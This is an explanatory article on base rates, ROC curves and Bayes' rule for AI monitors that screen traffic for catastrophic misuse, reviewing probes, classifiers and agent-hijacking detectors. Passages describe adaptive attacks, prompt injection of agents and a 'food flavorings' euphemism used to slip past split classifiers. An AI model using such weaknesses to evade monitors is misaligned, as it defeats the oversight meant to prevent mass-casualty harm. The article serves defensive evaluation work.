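# Base rates and signal detection in monitoring AI systems for rare catastrophic misuse

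## How a detector, a threshold and Bayes' rule fit together

AI companies use automated monitors to scan their models' traffic for catastrophic misuse, meaning attempts to get help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack or another act that could cause mass casualties or comparable damage. Someone has to decide how easily a monitor should raise an alarm and, when it does, how much weight to give the alarm. Signal detection theory describes how well noisy evidence separates two kinds of case, and what errors follow from a given alarm threshold. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm reflects real misuse, which depends on how common misuse is as well as on the quality of the monitor.

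### What a monitor does

A monitor scores an item (a prompt, a conversation, sometimes everything an account has done) and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the monitor flags the item, and the flag triggers some action. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's monitors, which are Claude models with a special prompt or extra training, can add instructions that steer the main model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. Anthropic can also warn a user or close their account after a pattern of violations. Elsewhere in the industry, a flag may lead to human review or a report to the authorities.

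*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes, which Google DeepMind has deployed and which can reduce a conversation to a single score using little compute. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the internal states a language model already produces as it processes a prompt. The simplest probe multiplies the state at each token (a word or fragment of a word) by a fixed set of weights, averages the results over the whole prompt, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long document, so Kramár and colleagues also built probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of the mean. Anthropic's production system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also begins with a linear probe.

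A detector's score is imperfect evidence of misuse. Kramár and colleagues worked on cyberattacks, where harmful prompts look very much like requests from people defending networks, and somewhat like ordinary programming. A dual-use request has both legitimate and harmful uses, and its text alone does not show which one the sender intends. Some harmless items will therefore score high and some harmful ones low, so any threshold an operator picks will produce errors.

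### Two overlapping distributions

Signal detection theory starts from this overlap. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a walker on a foggy night who thinks someone may be approaching. The walker combines the sound of footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume into a single strength of evidence. That strength tends to be greater when someone is there, but it varies between occasions even when the facts are the same.

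If an operator plotted a monitor's scores for all harmless items, they would form a hump. The scores for harmful items would form another hump further to the right, overlapping the first. In the standard version of signal detection theory, both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width. The distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations, is the separation, written d′ ("d prime"). At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the score is useless. At a d′ of 4, they barely overlap.

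The threshold is a vertical line through this picture. Everything to the right of it gets a flag, which leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless item | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, also called the true-positive rate, recall or sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. Each of these rates is calculated within one row of the table, so none of them depends on how common harmful items are. A monitor can therefore be tested on a set with a different proportion of harmful items than it will meet in use, but these rates alone don't show how likely a flagged item is to be harmful.

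Under the equal-width model, a tester can recover the separation from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia article (Wixted, 2026), shows why this conversion is useful with an example of two people who try to pick out faces they have seen before. The first correctly recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognizes" 16% of the new ones. The second scores 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are equally good, and the second person says "yes" more readily. Averaging their accuracy over old and new faces would make the second person's memory look worse, because the first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%. Similarly, two companies could run equally good monitors and publish very different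 error rates.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the monitor's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from high to low. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where it flags everything. A useless score produces the diagonal between these corners, and a larger d′ bows the curve up toward the top left. Each threshold corresponds to one operating point on the curve. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor along its curve, so a higher hit rate at the same false-alarm rate requires a better score.

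Outsiders can easily confuse the two kinds of change. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic knowingly accepted a high number of false positives on biology requests to Fable 5 because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch. A falling false-alarm rate is welcome, but outsiders also need the hit rate to tell whether the classifier improved or the threshold merely rose.

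The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. For medical tests, Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, interpreted it as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Chance performance gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92. The AUC averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would use.

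Real scores may not form two bell curves of equal width. If the scores of harmful items vary much more than those of harmless ones, as in one of the cases Landy works through, the curves cross twice, and a very low score is evidence of harm, like a very high one. For any pair of curves, an ideal decision-maker needs only the likelihood ratio from the evidence, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the item is harmful than if it is harmless.

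### From a flag to a probability

The hit rate answers the question "if this item is harmful, how likely is a flag?" The person looking at a flag has the opposite question: given the flag, how likely is it that the item is harmful? Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, also called prevalence, which is the share of all screened items that are truly misuse. If 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 999. For a flag, the likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The same rule, rearranged, gives the precision (or positive predictive value), the share of flags that are true:

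precision = (hit rate × base rate) / [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% checks 10,000 items, of which 10 are harmful. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful items and 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 100. Of the 109 flags, 9 are true, so the precision is about 8%. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same result. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by the likelihood ratio of 90 gives odds of about 1 to 11 that a flagged item is harmful.

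This is an excellent monitor, with a d′ of about 3.6 and an AUC of about 0.995 under the equal-width model, yet eleven of every twelve flags are false. A flag still raises the chance that an item is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 12, and only one of the 9,891 items without a flag is harmful.

Moving the threshold changes the mixture. The table shows results for the same monitor on the same 10,000 items at different thresholds, measured in standard deviations above the average harmless score.

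| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 99% | 10% | 10 | 999 | 1% |
| 2.33 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 3.09 | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 41% |

The likelihood ratio of 90 in the middle row is an average over all items above the threshold. An item that only just crosses it has a ratio of about 6.6, the relative height of the two curves at that point, and its odds of being harmful are roughly 1 to 150. An item at 5 standard deviations has a ratio near 100,000, and its odds of being harmful are about 100 to 1. Keeping the score along with the flag therefore gives an operator much more information than keeping the flag alone. The figures for 5 standard deviations depend on the far tails of the normal curves, where real scores are least likely to fit.

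### Origins

Wixted traces the idea that perception is a noisy measurement to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, who treated people's mistakes in comparing weights as data about the noise. The decision rule came from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved in 1933 that a cut-off on the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible hit rate for any tolerated false-alarm rate. Their two types of error correspond to false alarms and misses.

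The application came from war, where radar engineers had to tell aircraft from noise on a screen. *Statistical Decision Theory* gives the example of a crew deciding whether to drop a depth charge on what might be an enemy submarine. The Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan worked out the general theory in the early 1950s, according to a history in Acoustics Today (2021). Wesley Peterson, Theodore Birdsall and William Fox published its mathematics in 1954 as "The theory of signal detectability". That same year, *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied it to people watching for faint lights against a uniform background. David Green and John Swets wrote the standard textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966, and the Association for Psychological Science credits Swets with a key role in extending the method to medical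 diagnosis.

Experimenters in this kind of laboratory work seldom had to deal with rare signals, because they decided how often the signal appeared, typically in half the trials. Clinical psychologists had no such control. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it yields more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. Most published tests were hard or impossible to judge by this standard, they wrote, partly because base rates were "virtually never reported". They also noticed that clinicians tended to mistake the probability of a sign given a diagnosis for the probability of the diagnosis given the sign, an error that *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later studied experimentally. In the example above, the same error would be to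 read a 90% hit rate as a 90% probability that a flag is correct.

*Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reviews a 1983 study of suicide prediction in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives, while more than half of the suicides occurred in the group rated low-risk. It reports that later prospective studies had similar results.

Meehl and Rosen's standard is hard on the monitor in the example too. A monitor that never flagged anything would make 10 errors in 10,000 items. The middle threshold in the table makes 101, and even the strictest makes 13. Landy gives a formula for the threshold that minimizes the total number of errors:

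threshold = d′/2 + ln(prior odds against harm)/d′

With odds of 999 to 1 against, this comes to about 3.7 standard deviations. The monitor then makes six or seven errors, about one of them a false alarm. That beats the base rate, but only by missing more than half of the harmful items. Hardly anyone guarding against a catastrophe would want that, because one miss may do far more harm than one false alarm. Landy's full formula has a further term for the harm from each kind of error.

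### Four assumptions

All of this arithmetic is sound. Whether it applies to catastrophic misuse of AI depends on four assumptions.

1. The base rate is known. In a laboratory the experimenter sets it. The operator of an AI service does not, and learns about misuse largely through the monitor whose flags the base rate is supposed to interpret. The number matters a great deal: if 1 item in 10,000 were harmful instead of 1 in 1,000, the precision in the worked example would fall from 8% to below 1%.

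2. The error rates are measurable. Harmless traffic is plentiful, so an operator can estimate the false-alarm rate. The hit rate requires a supply of items known to be harmful, and real cases of catastrophic misuse are very scarce. Test cases have to stand in for them, and the answer may depend on which ones the tester picks. Kramár and colleagues keep separate miss rates for short attacks, attacks spread over several turns, attacks buried in long documents, and jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's safeguards).

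3. The event is well defined. The theory has two states of the world, and every item belongs to one of them. A dual-use request may be harmful from one sender and innocent from another, and a single plot may run through many conversations, none of them alarming alone. It is then unclear what the monitor should count as one item, or what would make its flag true.

4. The signal does not react to the detector. A tumor does not change its appearance because the hospital has bought a new scanner. A person whose request a monitor has blocked can reword it and try again. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, meaning attacks that adjust to the defense. As misusers adjust, the curve of harmful scores slides left toward the harmless one, and the hit rate from the last test overstates what the monitor now catches.

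## Why almost all flags are false when misuse is rare

In the example above, one item in a thousand was harmful. Catastrophic misuse is presumably much rarer, and a large AI service handles far more than 10,000 items. The following example uses round, illustrative figures.

Suppose a service carries a billion conversations a day, and 1 in 10 million is an attempt at catastrophic misuse, which makes 100 harmful conversations a day. A monitor with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05% flags 95 of them. It also flags 0.05% of the other 999,999,900 conversations, which is about 500,000. Only one flag in roughly 5,300 is true, a precision of about 0.02%. If a human reviewer needed five minutes for each flag, one day's flags would occupy about 5,200 people for an eight-hour shift.

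How low would the false-alarm rate have to be for half the flags to be true? True and false flags must then be equal in number:

hit rate × base rate = false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

With a hit rate of 95% and a base rate of 1 in 10 million, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10.5 million for half of its flags to be true. That is more than 5,000 times lower than its actual rate of 0.05%. Improving the hit rate would barely help, because catching every harmful conversation in a billion would add only five true flags to the half million false ones.

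The base rate in this example is a guess, so the table repeats the calculation with other base rates, keeping the traffic and the monitor the same.

| Base rate | Harmful conversations a day | True flags | False flags | Precision | False-alarm rate at which half the flags are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 500,000 | 16% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500,000 | 1.9% | 1 in 105,000 |
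| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 950 | 500,000 | 0.19% | 1 in 1.05 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 95 | 500,000 | 0.019% | 1 in 10.5 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 9 or 10 | 500,000 | 0.0019% | 1 in 105 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | about 1 | 500,000 | 0.00019% | 1 in 1.05 billion |

The number of false flags barely changes because it depends on the harmless traffic. From the third row down, the total number of flags also barely changes, so an operator could hardly tell a service with a thousand dangerous users from one with none by counting flags.

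### How strong the evidence has to be

The requirement is simpler to state as a likelihood ratio. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, derives it for the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence if released before trial. If a share α of the flags is to be true at a base rate of π, then

likelihood ratio ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

For half the flags to be true, the likelihood ratio must equal the odds against misuse. The required ratio is about 32 at a base rate of 3%, 99 at 1%, and about 10 million at 1 in 10 million. The monitor in the example has a likelihood ratio of 1,900, which is high enough for the first two base rates but not the third.

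Courtroom tools do much worse. Pollanen puts their likelihood ratios between 2 and 6, while police typically re-arrest 2 to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony. In data on 4,743 people from Broward County, Florida, the "high risk" label of a tool called COMPAS had a hit rate of 39.6% and a false-alarm rate of 9.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3. In those data 47% of the labels were correct, but violence was unusually common, at 17.3%, partly because it was defined more broadly. At a base rate of 3%, only 12% of the labels would be correct.

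The formula is Bayes' rule rearranged, and Pollanen acknowledges that epidemiologists have long known it. The paper's argument about recalibration has more practical value. Recalibrating a score means rescaling it so that, for example, 20% of the items scored 0.2 are harmful. If the rescaling keeps the items in the same order, the tool flags the same items at the corresponding threshold, with the same likelihood ratio. An operator who finds that most flags are false can therefore use recalibration to correct the reported probabilities, but not to make the flags more accurate.

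Calling the limit a "wall" slightly overstates it, since raising the threshold usually increases the likelihood ratio. But Pollanen notes that to reach 50% precision, existing courtroom tools would need a threshold so high that they would miss most of the people they are meant to identify.

### Intruders, spies and football fans

Computer security researchers recognized this problem decades ago. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, producing a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each affects ten records, the base rate of intrusion records is 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

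If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If its hit rate fell to 70%, that share would drop only to 58%. If its false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the share would drop to 2%, even with a perfect hit rate. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate was the limiting factor, and doubted that any detector could achieve a rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of intrusions.

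These inputs were assumptions, and Axelsson called the probabilities subjective, but the conclusion requires only that intrusions be rare. Axelsson also expected the problem to worsen, since faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in intrusions. Similarly, if an AI company's ordinary traffic doubles while misuse stays constant, the base rate and the precision both fall by almost half.

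The share of unflagged items that are harmless can make a monitor look better than it is. Axelsson pointed out that this share is close to 100% whatever the detector's hit rate. In the example of the billion conversations, more than 99.999999% of those without a flag are harmless, but the figure would still be 99.99999% if the monitor were switched off.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same reasoning to people. The Department of Energy was using polygraphs to screen staff at its laboratories for spies. The council's committee worked out what to expect from 10,000 employees of whom 10 were spies, at two thresholds:

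| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

Both rows assume an AUC of 0.90, which is generous. The National Research Council's committee found a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data and expected real screening to be less accurate. The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9% correctly, a comparison Meehl and Rosen had called for half a century earlier. The committee called the choice between the two rows unacceptable and advised against relying on the polygraph for this kind of screening.

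Both of those examples were calculations, but a deployed system gave similar results at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where police ran automated face recognition on about 170,000 football fans. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* reports that the software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches with persons of interest, and 2,297 of the matches were wrong. Its precision was 7%, even though it falsely flagged fewer than 1.5% of the crowd. Any detector with a small error rate would perform similarly in a large crowd with few persons of interest.

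### What a high AUC leaves out

Developers often summarize a detector by its AUC, but a detector can have a very high AUC while nearly all its flags are false. The monitor in the example has an AUC of about 0.9998 under the equal-width model. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is the same in every row of the first table, while precision falls from 16% to 0.00019%.

AUC is also a poor guide when misuse is rare because it averages the hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1, and an operator can use only the lowest of them. At a base rate of 1 in 10 million, an operator who wants half the flags to be true needs a false-alarm rate of no more than about 1 in 10 million. One monitor could catch all misuse at such rates and another none, and their AUCs could still differ by only 0.0000001.

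Under the normal curves from the previous section, a monitor with a separation, d′, of 3 has an AUC of about 0.98, but it misses almost all harmful items when its false-alarm rate is held to 1 in 10 million. That rate requires a threshold 5.2 standard deviations above the average harmless score. The average harmful score is only 3 standard deviations above the harmless average, so a harmful item must score 2.2 standard deviations above the harmful average to be flagged. About 1.4% of harmful items do. Catching half of them at the same false-alarm rate requires a d′ of 5.2, which puts the average harmful score at the threshold.

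| d′ | AUC | Hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.07% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 12% |
| 5.2 | 0.9999 | 50% |
| 6.8 | 0.999999 | 95% |

On a chart of benchmark results, the last three rows would be hard to tell apart.

The monitor in the example has a d′ of about 4.9. If its operator raised the threshold until the false-alarm rate was 1 in 10 million, the monitor would catch about 40 of the day's 100 harmful conversations and raise 100 false flags. Precision would rise from 0.02% to nearly 30%, but the monitor would lose more than half of its hits. These figures again depend on the far tails of the normal curves, and a handful of strange but harmless conversations with very high scores would be enough to ruin the result.

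Real ROC curves can also cross, and then the monitor with the higher AUC may not be the better one for the job. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated two classifiers that the full AUC could not distinguish, although one was clearly better at low false-alarm rates and the other at high ones. Plotting the curves showed the difference.

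### Recent tests of AI monitors

Most evaluations of AI monitors don't resemble the conditions of use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examines detectors for attacks on AI agents that handle someone's email or payments. An attacker plants instructions in a message or web page, and an agent that reads them can start working for the attacker. The detector looks for signs of this in the record of the agent's actions. In the eleven earlier evaluations that the paper audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

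The team then built its own detectors and calculated how they would perform if attacks were rare. One was a simple statistical classifier that used the tools the agent had called and features such as the number of steps. The team set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On test data, it had an AUC of 0.879, a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 19%. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, 7.6% of its flags would be true, with 12.2 false flags for every true one. If 0.1% of sessions did, the share of true flags would fall to 0.4%.

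Abbasi and colleagues also found that the classifier's precision depends on the kind of harmless sessions it monitors. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions, but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. The 7.6% figure came from a test set in which about a quarter of the harmless sessions were hard. A monitor's false-alarm rate therefore depends on its users as well as on the monitor itself. This threefold difference is small compared with the differences in the first table, but an operator can measure it, unlike the base rate.

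The same effect can harm some groups more than others. Pollanen describes a hypothetical case in which heavier policing gives one group longer records, including members who would never commit violence. Both groups have a base rate of 3%, and the tool's hit rate is 62.4% in each. The false-alarm rate is 1.1% in the less policed group and 14.8% in the other, so 64% of flags are correct in the first group and 11% in the second. Virologists and security researchers are in a comparable position with AI monitors, since their ordinary work contains many of the signs that the monitors look for.

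Better detectors helped somewhat. A small neural network that used the order of the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.936 and a precision of 24% at the 2% attack rate, though its hit rate on test data was only 68%. Abbasi and colleagues also tried AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. On recorded runs from a benchmark called AgentDojo, its precision was 9.6% with Llama 3.3 70B and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 32% figure is very uncertain (its confidence interval runs from 20% to 59%), and precision with Claude Sonnet 5.5 was only 5.4% on a different benchmark. One classifier based on the text of the sessions was almost perfect, but it had learned quirks of how its benchmark's data was generated, and it did no better than chance on AgentDojo.

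*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets monitors a harder task, which is to predict misconduct before it happens. The benchmark has 1,000 sequences of actions in fields such as law, politics and cybersecurity. Half lead up to something unethical, and the monitor sees only the earlier steps, each of which looks defensible in isolation. The researchers adjusted the precision to a base rate of 8%, their estimate of the share of malicious queries in real chatbot traffic, which they admit is only a proxy for how often an AI agent misbehaves. They counted a monitor as informative if it missed no more than 25% of the unethical sequences and at least 70% of its flags were true. None of the models whose results they highlight managed both:

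| Model | Miss rate | Precision at a base rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (without reasoning) | 27% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 90% |

The second row would have passed with a slightly more lenient cut-off. The base rate matters more for catastrophic misuse, and a base rate of 8 percent is 800,000 times as high as 1 in 10 million. GPT-5.4 had perfect precision because it raised no false alarms on a few hundred harmless sequences, but that is too few to show whether its false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million.

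### Better ways to report performance

Critics of ROC curves often recommend the precision-recall curve instead, which plots precision against the hit rate as the threshold moves. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can mislead when harmful cases are rare, because readers misinterpret specificity, the share of harmless items that a test correctly leaves unflagged. The monitor that raised half a million false flags had a specificity of 99.95%, which sounds close to perfect.

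Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve hides nothing, since anyone can calculate the precision from a point on the curve and a base rate. In one of their simulations, the same point corresponds to a precision of 87% when there are 9 negative cases for each positive one, and 39% when there are 99. The precision-recall curve reflects only the test set's base rate. This is a serious drawback for AI monitors, whose test sets may be half harmful. Abbasi and colleagues avoid this problem by recalculating the curve for a stated base rate, using the hit and false-alarm rates from the whole test set.

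Many researchers use the area under the precision-recall curve to choose between models. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that it is superior to AUC for rare events. They found 424 papers that made this claim, 167 of them without citing any source. They also proved that when a harmless item ranks just above a harmful one, swapping the two raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve more near the top. They argue that the choice between the measures should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the events are. Where misses are very harmful, as in cancer screening, they recommend AUC, because the cases that a test misses are those with low scores.

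The advice to use AUC when misses are very harmful, as they are in catastrophic misuse, assumes that the operator will choose a low threshold. A cancer clinic may be able to use one, but a service with a billion conversations a day can't unless responding to a flag takes extremely few resources, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 10 million flags a day. Most of the ranking that AUC measures is at false-alarm rates too high for such a service to use.

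McDermott and colleagues also found that the area under the precision-recall curve tends to favor improvements in groups where harmful cases are more common. In a simulation with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%, selecting models by this measure improved performance on the group with the higher rate and, in one version, worsened it on the other. By the same logic, a company that uses this measure to choose one monitor for all kinds of misuse could improve its detection of cyberattacks while neglecting biological weapons, because attempts at cyberattacks are more frequent.

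A more direct approach is to fix a very low false-alarm rate and report the hit rate there. The operator can derive the false-alarm rate from the number of flags staff can review. When nearly all flags are false, the number of flags is almost exactly the traffic multiplied by the false-alarm rate, so a team that can review 1,000 of a billion conversations needs a rate of 1 in a million. Published work usually uses much higher rates. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of, for example, 10%, and the paper on LlamaFirewall, the package that includes AlignmentCheck, reports hit rates at 1%.

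Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to fixed limits on the false-alarm rate. They see no basis for such limits in decision theory, because whether a rate is tolerable depends on how common the disease is and how many cases the test finds. This criticism is fair when a limit is chosen because it sounds strict, but it has less force when the limit comes from the size of a review team, which can check only so many flags whatever the benefits and drawbacks of each one.

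Measuring such low rates takes a lot of work. The near-perfect text classifier in the study by Abbasi and colleagues raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, which shows only that its false-alarm rate was probably below 0.4%. At a billion conversations a day, a rate of 0.4% would produce 4 million false flags daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, a tester would need about 30 million harmless conversations with no false alarms. A large company has that much traffic, but someone would have to check whether any conversations the monitor flagged were in fact harmless.

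Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, recommend reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. Their example is a defense against fraudulent video calls that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of legitimate calls. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of calls are attacks, 8.3% at 0.1% and 0.9% at 0.01%. Reporting the range makes the dependence on the base rate clear. For catastrophic misuse, however, the plausible range is so wide that the reported precision might run from 16% to almost zero, as in the first table. It is more useful to publish the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in actual use, with the false-alarm rate broken down by type of harmless traffic, because readers can then apply whatever base rate they find credible.

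### How many false flags are too many

Whether a monitor with a precision of 0.02% is worth using depends on how much good a true flag does and how much harm a false one does. Ovarian tumor surgery is a less extreme example of this tradeoff. Surgeons must choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one, which is appropriate if the tumor is malignant. According to Van Calster and colleagues, a common recommendation is to choose the extensive operation once the probability of malignancy reaches 10%. Surgeons who follow it accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, judging the benefit of a necessary one to be nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. Clinicians in different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so the number they would accept ranges from 19 down to 1.5.

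The monitor in the example raises about 5,300 false flags for each true one. It is worth running if a true flag does more than 5,300 times as much good as a false flag does harm. If a flag sends the conversation to a second automated check that costs one cent, the checks cost $5,000 a day, or a little over $50 for each harmful conversation flagged. That is a trivial expense compared with a possible mass-casualty attack. If a flag closes the user's account, the monitor closes the accounts of half a million innocent people a day. Most fire alarms are false too, as Scientific American observes, and people put up with them because leaving a building for a few minutes is a small inconvenience.

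Each flag in the example still raises the odds of misuse 1,900-fold. The flagged conversations include 95 of the day's 100 harmful ones but make up only one two-thousandth of the traffic, so a slower and more careful check of them becomes practical. The National Research Council noted that medicine uses imperfect screening tests this way when a more accurate follow-up test exists. No such test existed for the polygraph, and the committee advised that agencies using it at all should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. Pollanen's argument is similarly limited to decisions that need high confidence about one individual, such as keeping someone in jail.

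False flags also affect the people who read them, which a simple ratio doesn't capture. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if most were false, even when there were few enough to investigate every one. At five minutes a flag, a reviewer in the example would handle 96 a day and see a true one about once in eleven working weeks. By then many reviewers would be clicking "harmless" out of habit, so it would be a mistake to send the raw flags straight to people even if the company could afford to hire enough reviewers.

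## How staged checks, human review and restricted access make flags more reliable

The usual way to handle a low base rate is to test in stages. A quick first test screens everything, and a slower, more accurate test examines only what the first one flags. Computer security teams already work this way. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, gives rough daily figures for the monitoring system at the University of North Carolina Wilmington: 10,000 "notable behaviors", 100 alarms, and two to four real security incidents. If the alarms cover all the incidents, 2 to 4% of alarms are real, compared with 0.02 to 0.04% of notable behaviors.

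### When likelihood ratios multiply

With two tests, Bayes' rule gains a factor:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the first test × likelihood ratio of the second test

The last factor is the second test's likelihood ratio among items that the first test has flagged. A ratio measured on ordinary traffic can replace it only if the tests are conditionally independent. This means that a false alarm from the first test on a harmless item does not change the chance of a false alarm from the second, and that the same is true of misses on harmful items.

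In the example of a billion conversations a day, the monitor flagged 95 of the 100 harmful ones, along with 500,000 harmless ones. Suppose a second monitor checks those flags. On ordinary traffic it has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, for a likelihood ratio of 90. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps about 86 of the true flags and 5,000 of the false ones.

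Suppose both monitors react to the same feature, such as virology vocabulary. The second monitor still flags only 1% of harmless conversations overall, but it flags 40% of the harmless ones that the first monitor flagged. Its effective likelihood ratio therefore falls from 90 to 2.25.

| | True flags | False flags | Precision | Reviewers needed at five minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 95 | 500,000 | 0.019% | 5,200 |
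| Second monitor added, independent errors | 86 | 5,000 | 1.7% | 53 |
| Second monitor added, shared false alarms | 86 | 200,000 | 0.043% | 2,100 |

The second monitor's results on ordinary traffic would be identical in the last two rows. To find out which row applies, the operator has to run the second monitor on the traffic the first one flagged and count how many harmless items it also flags.

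Staging also loses some hits, because a harmful conversation now has to trigger both monitors. The loss is smaller when the monitors miss the same conversations. If the 5 conversations that the first monitor misses are among the 10 that the second would miss, the pair catches 90 instead of 86. A low threshold at the first stage also limits the loss, and the extra false alarms matter little if the second stage can remove them.

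Shared misses do more damage when either monitor can block an item by itself. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful items, together they will miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Safety engineers compare layered defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, which protect well as long as their holes don't line up.

### Anthropic's two designs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this picture to describe a system in which one classifier checks the user's prompt, another checks the AI model's reply, and either can block the exchange. Both learn from examples that a language model writes using a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone purify restricted chemicals. The system raised the share of refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage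 points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it is a rough estimate based on about 19 extra refusals.

These two classifiers each processed only half of the exchange, and attackers could make both halves look innocent, for instance by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore replaced them with an exchange classifier, which processes the reply together with the prompt. Running it on all traffic took 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the researchers put a test that needed less compute in front of it.

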